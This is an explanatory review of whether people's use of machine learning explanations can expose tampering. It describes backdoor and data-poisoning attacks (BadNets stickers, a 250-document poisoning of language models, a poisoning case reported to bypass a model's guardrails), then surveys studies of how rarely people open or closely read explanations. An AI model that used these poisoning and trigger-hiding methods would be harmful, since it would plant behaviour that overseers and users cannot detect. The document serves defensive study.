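# Whether people use explanations to detect tampering with machine learning models

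## What tampering is and how an explanation could expose it

Tampering with a machine learning model means deliberately and secretly changing it through its training data, its training process or its weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The attacker usually wants a model that misbehaves on certain chosen inputs and looks normal on everything else. An explanation is any output meant to show why a model gave an answer or what its internal parts represent, such as a heat map laid over a photograph or a paragraph of stated reasons. Researchers have proposed explanations as a safeguard because a reader might notice that something is wrong. Whether this works depends on how often people open explanations, what makes them stop looking, and whether the explanations would show the tampering to someone who did look.

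### The stop sign and the sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of tampering in *BadNets*. They started with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a picture the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) to some of the training photographs, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Planting examples in the training data like this is called data poisoning. The network learns the planted rule along with the correct ones. The result is a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger (here, the added picture).

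The poisoned networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. On photographs without stickers, their average accuracy ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an untampered network, so they would pass the accuracy test that a customer runs before accepting a model. However, the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the untampered network. A customer who had an untampered network for comparison might have suspected a problem, but a customer who paid someone else to do the training because it is expensive would not have one.

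The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this kind of attack backdoor poisoning, and uses "model poisoning" for another form of tampering, in which the attacker changes the trained model directly. NIST also describes a cruder attack that degrades a model on all its inputs. Routine performance monitoring usually catches that attack, but a backdoor barely changes the measurements. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, but *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports a case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 language model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

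An attacker may need very little poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, though 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The study did not test whether such a backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors planted at the same early stage can survive it, and that capability tests on clean inputs did not reveal them.

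Searching the training data for poison also has limits. In experiments on small models, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that poisoned examples that have little effect alone can create a backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting examples. Someone who audits a dataset on its own may therefore judge it harmless. Explanations are one way to inspect the finished model instead.

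### What each kind of explanation would show

Some explanations concern a single prediction. The most common is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write this as f(x) = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_d, where f(x) is the model's output for an input with d parts and each g is the score of one part. For images, software draws the scores as a heat map. A good heat map for the stop-sign model would highlight the sticker when the sign has one. On an ordinary stop sign, it would highlight the lettering or the octagonal edge, as it would for a model that had not been tampered with.

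Another method ranks the training examples by their influence on the prediction. For a stickered sign, the top of the list should contain the planted photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit", which would be very clear evidence of tampering. But the method needs the training data, which a customer may never have received. A written rationale, in which a model states reasons for its answer in words, is easier to read but also more likely to mislead. A stop-sign model that could write might mention the sticker, or it might justify the wrong answer with a fluent sentence about the shape of speed-limit signs.

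Other explanations describe the model's internal parts. In the last image-processing layer of their poisoned networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active if and only if the sticker was present. Software can synthesise a picture of what such neurons respond to, which here would ideally resemble a yellow square. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as how strongly "zebra" depends on stripes. A user who tested "yellow square" against "speed limit" would get a high score, but would first have to suspect yellow squares. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require that guess. It breaks the network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, which people or other models can then label in words. One feature of the stop-sign model might be labelled "yellow sticky note" and push the output towards "speed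 limit", but the user would still have to find it among all the others.

### Why ordinary inputs give so little away

Nearly everything in that list works best on a photograph that contains the sticker, which the person reading explanations seldom has. Suppose one sign in a million bears the sticker. Someone who studies heat maps for a thousand randomly chosen signs then has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it even once. A careful attacker can lower that chance further by putting the sticker up only at the target junction and on the day of the attack.

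Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure this difficulty in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They compute how similar a faulty model's explanations are to a sound model's on inputs that do not contain the suspicious feature. If the similarity is high, even an attentive reader who has only ordinary inputs will find almost nothing in the explanations that reveals the fault.

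Looking inside the model does not fully solve the problem. The neurons that respond to the sticker are inactive on clean photographs, so an analyst who examines the neurons active on ordinary inputs will miss them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, argue that this dependence on a particular dataset is partly why such tools have seldom found previously unknown faults. Methods that synthesise their own images do not depend on a dataset in this way, so they have at least a chance of producing the sticker without being given an example of it.

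### The chain of steps

An explanation can expose tampering only if six steps succeed in order. Suppose the supplier of the stop-sign model might publish a page of sample heat maps with it for customers. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies only if all the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | For the stop-sign model | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is available | The supplier publishes the page | 0.8 |
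| Someone opens it | A customer clicks on the link | 0.25 |
| The person reads it | The customer looks long enough to see which areas glow | 0.5 |
| It carries a sign of the tampering | At least one heat map marks a sticker | 0.1 |
| The reader recognises the sign | The customer takes the glowing sticker for a fault | 0.4 |
| The reader acts | The customer reports it or stops using the model | 0.5 |

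The chance that a given customer exposes the backdoor is the product of these probabilities, 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500. If every customer opened the page and read it closely, the chance would be eight times higher, at 0.016. It would still be under 2%, because even a careful reader can't see a sticker that the heat map doesn't show.

Each customer has a one in 500 chance of raising the alarm, and the probability that at least one of a thousand customers does so is about 8%. It is this low because all thousand look at the same page, and nobody can raise the alarm unless the supplier published that page and it marks a sticker. Both hold with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. In that case each customer has a chance of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.025, so at least one of the thousand will almost certainly speak up. Even a million customers would not raise the probability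 above 8%. If the thousand customers' chances were independent, it would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

The same arithmetic applies, less strictly, to recognition. Customers who have all had the same training, or none, will tend to overlook the same things. They could detect more if they saw heat maps of different photographs, including some with odd objects stuck to the signs, or a second kind of explanation that might show what the heat maps miss.

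### Accidental faults as stand-ins

Much of the evidence on whether people notice a faulty model comes from experiments that simulate accidental faults. One such fault is reliance on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Adebayo and colleagues created a spurious cue by adding a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the children below puberty in a dataset, so that a network trained to estimate age from bones could rely on the tag. They then measured how often adding the tag to an X-ray without one switched the network's answer to the youngest group. Researchers measure a backdoor's success rate in the same way, using a trigger such as a sticker instead of the tag.

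He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, compare backdoors to spurious correlations. In both cases, training has tied a simple feature to a label, and the model behaves well until some artefact appears in the input. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto photographs of cats in a standard image collection, and afterwards a hat on some other subject pushed the classifier towards "cat". They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in a classifier nobody has tampered with, because of what the collection's tennis-ball photographs look like. They conclude that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. A customer who sees a heat map highlight a hat has found something odd, but cannot tell from the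 heat map alone whether anyone tampered with the model.

Unlike a hospital tag in an X-ray, a trigger is something an attacker wants to hide. The tag appears in routine X-rays, so explanations of routine cases may highlight it, whereas an attacker can pick a trigger that routine inputs never contain. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows what a defence assumes can also choose a trigger that violates the assumption, and Baniecki and Biecek describe attacks that disguise the explanation itself.

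People who miss an accidental cue will plausibly miss a hidden one too, but the same inference is shakier for explanation methods. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested the same methods on both kinds of fault and found that a method good at flagging one could be poor at flagging the other. A crude trigger may even stand out more than an accidental cue. Simple statistics were enough for He and colleagues to pick out trigger words, because the words followed their labels so closely. However, they had poisoned 20% of the training examples, a far larger share than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues.

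Some researchers avoid the stand-in by planting backdoors themselves and testing whether a tool helps people find them. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which reports on a contest of this kind, describes such tests as a basic sanity check, since not every real fault resembles a planted one.

### Who is reading

Whether someone can complete this chain of steps depends on their role. An end user, such as a vehicle fleet operator or a doctor reading an X-ray, sees explanations one case at a time while doing another task. End users rarely choose the inputs and have no second model for comparison. These conditions make the early steps doubtful. The last step is doubtful too, because a user who notices a strange heat map may have nobody to report it to.

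Developers and analysts have more freedom, since they can run the model on any photograph, retrain it, and compare hundreds of explanations. But they are usually looking for ordinary bugs, and they may not have built the model they are checking. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, which will be used in a hospital. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag, and could examine every available explanation without knowing what to look for.

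A hired auditor, who may be a person or an AI agent, already suspects that something is hidden. Banerjee and Aarne divide the auditor's methods into black-box ones, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box ones, which examine its internals. An auditor will almost certainly open and read the explanation, which on the invented figures gives the 1.6% worked out above. The reason to hire one is that an auditor can also raise the other figures, by trying likely triggers one after another or by comparing the model with others known to be clean. We can infer very little about drivers from an auditor's success, or about someone with a week set aside for this work from drivers' click rates.

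## Usage records and interviews: how often people open explanations

The one-in-four chance that a customer opens the page of heat maps for the stop-sign model was invented, but researchers have measured similar behaviour in a tutoring program, in web browsing and, to a lesser extent, in hospitals. Their results range from 1% to 75%, partly because some researchers counted people who said they wanted an explanation and others counted people who opened one or clicked on a source. None of these studies was about tampering, so the figures describe people who had no particular reason to distrust the model.

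### A button in a tutoring program

Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, recorded every explanation that students opened in a program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, puzzles in which each variable must take a value compatible with the others. The program tracks how a student uses its buttons and compares the pattern with those of 110 earlier students. If the student resembles those who learned less, the program offers a hint, such as to use the Reset button less. A button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" opens a six-page explanation of the rules and scores behind the hint.

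The researchers recruited 72 people on a university campus and paid each of them $30 for a session of two and a half to three hours. The program classified 25 of them as not needing hints. Of the other 47, 30 received hints and could open explanations, and a control group of 17 received hints without explanations. The researchers showed the 30 where the button for explanations was and told them that using it was optional.

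Of the 30 participants, 24 opened at least one explanation, and all 24 opened their first at the first or second hint. On average, those 24 opened explanations for 75% of their hints. The average over all 30 is 60%, counting the six who never opened one as zero. Participants received only 2.6 hints each on average, so these figures cover people's first few hints and are weak evidence of how often they would open explanations after many more.

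Even the 24 did not go far into the explanation. About two-thirds of their page views were of the first two pages, which give the general reason for the hint and explain why the program rates the student as a weaker learner. Only one person pressed the button for more detail. Nobody opened the deepest page, which shows how the program calculates the rank of each possible hint. If someone had tampered with the ranking, that page would have been the most likely to reveal it.

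The researchers asked the six people who never opened an explanation why they hadn't. Each had received between one and three hints. Three answered that the hint was clear enough by itself. The other three had not wanted the hint. One of them wrote "I prefer to just skip and continue my job", and another expected the explanation to be as useless as the hint. People would have the same reasons to skip the explanations of a tampered model.

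In an earlier pilot, nine students pressed an "explain hint" button for 51% of their hints. The button opened a form asking which explanation they would have liked, so the figure measures requests for explanations. It is also inflated by an unknown amount, because the researchers had told the students that they wanted feedback on explanations. Even so, 14% of the forms said that no explanation was needed.

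In the main study, people who had opened explanations trusted the hints more than the control group did, though they did not learn significantly more. The comparison leaves out the six people who never opened an explanation, three of whom had not wanted the hints. The control group presumably includes some people like them, so part of the difference in trust may come from who chose to open explanations. If the explanations did cause the increase, they may work poorly as a safeguard, because a reader who opens one and finds nothing odd may check less afterwards.

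Some people stop looking at explanations because they think they have learned what they need. In trial sessions described in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), participants either left an interactive console alone or experimented with it a great deal. One participant used it only for the first few examples, to get a sense of how the model drew its boundaries, and said, "Once I get it in training, I don't need them when I predict." The researchers then added a demonstration video and a counter that reminded people to use the console. Stopping early is sensible with an ordinary model, but the user of a backdoored model would probably stop before the trigger appeared.

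### Wanting an explanation for an advertisement

A longer field study, lasting four weeks, measured whether people wanted explanations, not how often they opened them. For *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?*, Lee, Logas and colleagues recruited 60 people through an online platform and had them install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw. Up to six times a day, the extension showed them an advertisement they had seen in the past two hours and asked them to fill in a questionnaire. One question asked whether they would like to know more about why the advertisement had targeted them. Participants earned $0.50 for each completed questionnaire.

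The researchers discarded the first three days of answers, because novelty might have affected them, along with duplicates and items that were not advertisements. Of the remaining 4,251 advertisements, participants wanted an explanation for 1,281 (30%). The rate varied widely between people, with an average of 33% per person and a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. These are probably overestimates of how often the same people would open an explanation unprompted, because saying yes to a question takes less effort than finding and reading an explanation. The researchers also presented every advertisement as targeted, although some were not.

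People's reactions to an advertisement best predicted whether they wanted an explanation. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a "yes" change with each factor. Participants had rated how unexpected each advertisement was on a five-point scale, and each additional point multiplied the odds by about 3.3 (coefficient 1.20; e^1.20 ≈ 3.3). Someone with a 30% chance of wanting an explanation would have about a 59% chance if the advertisement were one point more unexpected. Each additional point of creepiness multiplied the odds by about 1.6. Stronger emotional reactions also raised the odds, as did the belief that the advertiser had used demographic information. Personality and general attitudes to privacy predicted almost nothing once the model included these reactions.

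Interviews with 36 of the participants gave similar results. People wanted explanations when an advertisement seemed to use information about them that the advertiser shouldn't have, when it was badly mistargeted, or when they wanted to test a theory about how the targeting worked. They did not want one when they thought they already understood the targeting, when the advertisement didn't interest them, or when they felt powerless to change anything. One person said "you just get numb to it". Repetition made some people curious and others indifferent, which is a question for experiments on habituation. The interviewers had favoured advertisements that provoked strong reactions, so the interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each reason is.

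If people open explanations because an output surprises them, backdoors are harder to catch, since they cause no surprise on ordinary inputs. Even when the trigger appears, the wrong output will surprise only someone who can tell that it is wrong. A passenger who sees a stop sign while the car reports a speed limit would be surprised, but a bank employee who sees a model approve a loan for an applicant with middling finances might not be. An attacker who wanted loans approved could choose such applicants.

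### Clicking on a source

The best figures on unprompted behaviour are for clicks on source links in search summaries, not for opening explanations. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI-written summary with links to its sources. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

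A source link leads to a web page that the summary cites. Reading that page might show that the summary is wrong, but not why the model wrote it, so the link is not an explanation of the model. Comparing source links with explanations is still useful because both are optional checks placed next to an answer that already looks complete. The 1% is approximate, since Pew Research Center counted only the first three links in each summary and had to rerun the searches in April to see what the summaries contained. The true figure would be close to those from the tutoring program only if the undercount were very large.

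| Study | What the researchers counted | Who and for how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conati and colleagues, main study | Explanations opened per hint | 24 students who opened at least one; a single session | 75% |
| The same, with non-openers as zero | Explanations opened per hint | All 30 students who could open them; a single session | 60% |
| Conati and colleagues, pilot | Hints for which students opened a request form | Nine students; a single session | 51% |
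| Lee and colleagues | "Yes" to wanting an explanation | 60 paid volunteers; four weeks | 30% |
| Pew Research Center | Visits with a click on a cited source | 900 US adults; one month | 1% |

The figures are lower in studies where the researchers drew less attention to what they were counting, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the cause. The figures also suggest a plausible range for the stop-sign example. The chance that a given customer exposes the backdoor would rise from one in 500 to about one in 200 if 60% of customers opened the page of heat maps, and fall to one in 12,500 if 1% did.

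The opening rate matters much less, however, when a thousand customers all look at the same page. At 1%, about ten of them would open the explanation, and the probability that at least one raises the alarm would be about 5%, compared with 8% at the original rate of 25%. A low opening rate does the most harm when each explanation has only one potential reader, as when a car produces a heat map of the sign in front of it that nobody but the driver will open.

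### Records from systems in daily use

Few researchers have published how often people open explanations in working clinical, fraud-detection or recommendation systems. The closest record comes from hospitals that use CONCERN, a system that estimates whether a patient is about to deteriorate. According to *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, CONCERN analyses nurses' records because nurses make entries more often or word them differently when a patient worries them. Two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group began using it on eight pilot units in July 2020 and on 16 more that September.

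The CONCERN Early Warning System has a "Detailed Prediction Screen", and the hospitals' electronic records log each time a clinician launches it. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) used these logs from four hospitals to test whether clinicians opened the screen more for some patients than for others. The number of launches did not differ significantly by the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or language. This result is encouraging about fairness, but it doesn't show whether clinicians opened the screen often or seldom. Researchers could calculate the opening rate from such logs by dividing the number of launches by the number of predictions that clinicians saw.

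Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method. Most ranked the factors that mattered to the model overall, such as age or blood lactate. Few connected the explanations to what clinicians did or how they worked. The studies therefore show that developers can produce explanations, but not that hospital staff read them.

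Better logs would still give an incomplete picture of how people use explanations. A click shows that a panel opened, but the person may have closed it at once or opened it by mistake. In the tutoring study, eye tracking showed that at least one student who opened explanations looked at them for less than a second per hint. Logs also don't capture reliance on an explanation that is always on the screen. They don't record motive either, so a clinician checking for a faulty model looks the same in the logs as one who wants to know which symptom to treat.

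The setting also affects how often people open explanations. The students in the tutoring study had just learned where the button was, knew that researchers were tracking their eyes, and had set aside hours for the program. None of this is true of a nurse with a dozen patients. Lee and colleagues discarded three days of data to reduce the effect of novelty, whereas the tutoring study took place entirely in single sessions of no more than three hours. The rate at which people open an explanation in their first hour with a system is therefore probably close to the highest a developer could expect later.

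### What professionals want from explanations

Interviews can reveal people's motives, which usage logs don't record. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A model gives each case a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. A team spends five to ten minutes on a case, mostly reviewing the details, and then one or two minutes discussing the decision.

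When the researchers asked what else they would like to see, the screeners were confident that they wanted to know why the model made its predictions, and they also asked what steps it took. The researchers then built a tool with several kinds of explanation, and 13 screeners tried it on real case descriptions with names changed and artificial data, producing 73 case analyses. The screeners named a list of the factors that had raised or lowered the score for that case as helpful in 91.8% of the analyses, and a sandbox for changing factors and seeing how the score changed in 16.4%. They never named the display of the factors that mattered most to the model overall.

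Zytek and colleagues conclude that the screeners had almost no interest in learning about the model. When screeners asked "why?" in interviews, they were mostly asking about the child. They wanted to know which facts in the family's history deserved attention, and an explanation that listed those facts was useful to them whether or not it helped them judge the model. Someone who reads an explanation to learn about a case will tend to take an odd entry as information about the case or as noise, rather than as a sign of tampering.

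One screener noticed that the tool showed two parents' missing dates of birth as a strong reason for a lower score, and wrote that they couldn't imagine this being protective. A spurious cue or a trigger might look like that in a list of factors, so a person with no technical training can recognise one during ordinary work. But the researchers saw the remark only because they had asked for comments after every case, and they treated it as a problem with how understandable the factors were.

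More often, screeners who disagreed with the model ignored it. After one case, the researchers asked a team whether the score had made them reconsider. The team said it had not, and that they were surprised it was so low. Another team looked again at the family's history after seeing a high score. Neither team investigated the model, and Zytek and colleagues saw no sign of screeners using explanations to correct its errors. They suggest that the screeners lacked time, already analysed every case thoroughly, and were uneasy about the model. Ignoring a suspicious score can protect the child in that case, but it leaves a tampered model in use for later cases. Some screeners and county officials thought the sandbox and comparisons with past cases could be useful in later reviews of unusual predictions, where someone with more time could check the model.

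Clinicians in a long-running case study behaved similarly. The team in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) was developing a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants, and it had assumed that doctors would need feature attributions. A developer was surprised when the clinicians did not ask for detailed explanations. They used a graph of the model's predictions for successive five-second windows instead. When the model predicted a 76% risk for one infant, the clinicians examined the graph and concluded that the risk was low. A data scientist on the project came to define explainability by "how much clinicians trust the output of the AI". By that definition, an explanation for a tampered model succeeds if clinicians keep trusting the model's output.

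People who work directly with explanation software give a different account. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 practitioners for half an hour each. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used models to diagnose disease, and twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loans. All 26 said that they look at feature attributions for each prediction that interests them. They were unanimous because the researchers interviewed only people who regularly used such methods. We also don't know how many predictions they pass over as uninteresting, and nobody checked their answers against a log.

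The interviews are more informative about how these people read explanations. The interviewees concentrate on the five to eight features that contribute most to a prediction, and 21 of them also check whether certain features push the output up or down. The child-welfare tool's developers encouraged the same habit by cutting the default view to ten factors after screeners complained about seeing more than 400. If the attribution is accurate, a short list is enough to reveal a trigger that is present in the input, because the trigger should be near the top.

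Eleven of these 26 practitioners said they understood the technical details of LIME, a common attribution method, and none understood the workings of any other method they used. Twenty-four disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was. Someone in that position who sees a strange feature ranked first has to decide whether the model or the explanation is at fault, and many would reasonably blame the explanation.

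### Whether anyone has tampering in mind

None of these professionals gave tampering as a reason for looking at explanations. The doctors and policy researchers used them to understand diagnoses and loan decisions, and the screeners used them to weigh the facts of a case. Two of the web users interviewed by Lee and colleagues came closest. One wondered whether an advertisement had reached him because of spyware on his computer, and another thought that an unusual advertisement might "maybe give me a virus or something". Both wanted an explanation because they suspected someone of malice, which is some evidence that suspicion leads people to seek explanations. But neither raised the possibility that someone had altered the model that selects advertisements.

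There is little evidence of what analysts do with the explanations they receive, even in computer security, where people assume they have adversaries and might be expected to worry more about tampering. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers on explanations in that field and classified 75 of them. Researchers had run user studies in only 14% of cases. 58% of the work aimed to help users of a model, such as an analyst who wants to know why a detector has labelled a program as malicious, while only 22.3% aimed to support the people who design and check models.

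The classification lists backdoors among the attacks. Nadeem and colleagues describe how an adversary can study explanations to learn a model's weaknesses and then use that knowledge to poison its training data. On the defensive side, they assign model verification to designers and demonstrate how a designer can use explanations to find and remove spurious features from a network attack detector. They also show cases in which the explanations would mislead the designer. Because this is a review of research, it records what researchers think explanations are for, and working analysts may use them for other things.

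People can notice an odd feature without suspecting tampering, as the screener who questioned the missing birth dates did. But a customer who is only curious about how the stop-sign model works will open the heat map for an ordinary stop sign. People don't have much reason to put stickers on a sign and check the heat map again unless they think someone may have planted something in the model.

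## Eye tracking and hidden checks: how closely people read explanations

Many systems show an explanation next to the answer, so people don't have to open it, but they may still not read it. The one-half probability of reading in the stop-sign example was invented. Researchers have tested how closely people read explanations by timing them, tracking their eyes, hiding an instruction in an explanation, and replacing real explanations with meaningless ones. As in the studies of opening rates, none of the participants were looking for tampering.

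### An instruction that most people missed

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared formats of explanation in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and were surprised by how little time people spent on the explanations. They paid people on an online platform to predict whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, credits, family background and tuition payments. Each participant judged 15 students, and for each one made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Of the 283 participants in the analysis, 72 saw no explanations, 74 saw the important entries in the table highlighted in colour, 63 saw a bar chart of each factor's contribution, and 74 read a text describing the contributions.

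In the second round, which tested the bar charts and the texts, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction, although all of them passed an ordinary attention check in the final questionnaire. The researchers first thought that almost nobody had taken the task seriously.

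The timings seemed to confirm this. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and the median time for a final choice was 5.9 seconds. A sample text explanation is about 270 words long, which would take most adults about a minute to read. Anyone checking the model for bias or a planted rule would have to read nearly 200 words before learning that being male slightly lowered the student's predicted chance of graduating.

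Spillner and colleagues came to doubt their own check because they had put it in the easiest task, where every participant's first choice was correct and matched the AI's suggestion, so participants had little reason to read the explanation. They also thought in retrospect that they had hidden the instruction too well. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct more often (75.1%) than those that took more than 20 seconds (66.8%), perhaps because people spent longer on the harder cases. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. The researchers concluded that participants had tried to do the task well and could often do so with a glance.

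However, accuracy in this experiment is weak evidence of how closely people read the explanations. Someone who copied the AI's suggestion every time without reading any explanation would have been right in 73% of cases.

The check may be a poor measure of effort, but it resembles using a backdoored model on ordinary cases, where any sign of tampering has to catch the attention of someone who already agrees with the answer. The 87% probably overstates how many people missed the instruction, because some may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. If only 13% of the customers who open the page of stop-sign heat maps read it closely enough, instead of half, the chance that a given customer exposes the backdoor falls from one in 500 to about one in 1,900. This estimate is pessimistic, since a glowing sticker is easier to spot than a sentence in a long text.

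The researchers also modelled what affected the time people took. When the AI's suggestion matched their first choice, participants took 54% as long over the final choice as when it contradicted that choice. Those shown bar charts took 3.2 times as long as those shown no explanation, and those shown text explanations took 4.0 times as long. Familiarity with AI and knowledge of the subject made no significant difference.

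Spending longer on explanations did not make people much better at judging the AI's suggestions. When the AI contradicted them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Among people with no AI experience who read the text explanations, the rates were 77% and 73%, so they found the text almost as convincing when the AI was wrong. People with AI experience did better with the same texts, switching at rates of 51% and 37%.

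### Where doctors look when the advice is dangerous

Eye tracking can separate, at least roughly, the time people spend on an explanation from the time they spend on the suggestion or the data, which timing can't do. It records fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still on one place. These show where someone looked but not what they understood.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses and four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription. The researchers had made up all six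 recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. The explanations on that screen averaged 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, which was not a clear difference. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommended doses.

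This is weak evidence that the doctors ignored the explanations. Fixations on the explanations rose by 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen, and the study was too small to detect such a rise reliably. Nagendran and colleagues also acknowledge that the explanations were identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each scenario. Studying them would not have shown a doctor that the advice was dangerous, and doctors might have looked longer at a visibly odd explanation.

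The doctors also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's output as when looking at the patient, the chart or the monitor (23.7 times a minute compared with 12.0). People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have concentrated less on the AI's output.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. They gave only 1.4 to a list of the three training examples that had most influenced the recommendation. Yet they looked at this list more than at any other explanation, relative to the space it took up, possibly because it contained more text. The low rating is unfortunate because such a list could reveal data poisoning.

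Most of the doctors rejected the dangerous advice anyway. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports on all 38 doctors in the same experiment, including 19 without usable eye-tracking data. When asked whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically, the doctors said yes in 83% of unsafe trials and 29% of safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes trials in which a doctor asked for a senior opinion. In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors accepted the unsafe advice.

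The doctors did not look at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's, so they could tell at once when the AI's dose was far from theirs. This comparison can protect a patient without anyone finding out why the model recommended such a dose. The researchers had deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, and the comparison would work less well against an attacker who changed doses only slightly.

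Other people have gone back to the evidence when the AI was wrong. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 56 medical students and doctors as they looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong for six of them. Half the participants could open a card that named a region of the X-ray to check and features to look for.

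When the advice was wrong, participants with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. Both groups looked back and forth less when the advice was right. Participants with access to the card still accepted the wrong advice without any recorded check in 31.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those without it. This comparison slightly favours the card because opening it counted as a check.

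Unlike most explanations, the card directed people to the X-ray and did not explain how the AI had reached its answer. It could help a doctor decide whether a patient had fluid around the lungs, but nothing in it could reveal a backdoor.

### Looking at the explanation instead of the evidence

Reading an explanation takes time that a person might otherwise spend checking the answer. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 16 nurses and ward managers as they accepted or declined an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. Each participant considered six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

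The median share of gaze on the suggestions and any explanations was 23.7% when explanations were shown and 18.8% when they were not. The share on the shift plan was lower with explanations, at 63.5% compared with 71.2%. Participants accepted almost as many suggestions without explanations (4.44 out of six) as with them (4.50). Most of those who engaged with the explanations found them useful, but three people missed them entirely.

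Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced some of the checking people would otherwise have done, and that people treated them as reassurance instead of evaluating them. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Shares of gaze add up to 100%, so reading any extra text lowers the plan's share. The average time spent on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers did not find a reliable change in absolute times. They also measured gaze on the suggestions and explanations together, so some of the increase may come from people rereading the suggestions.

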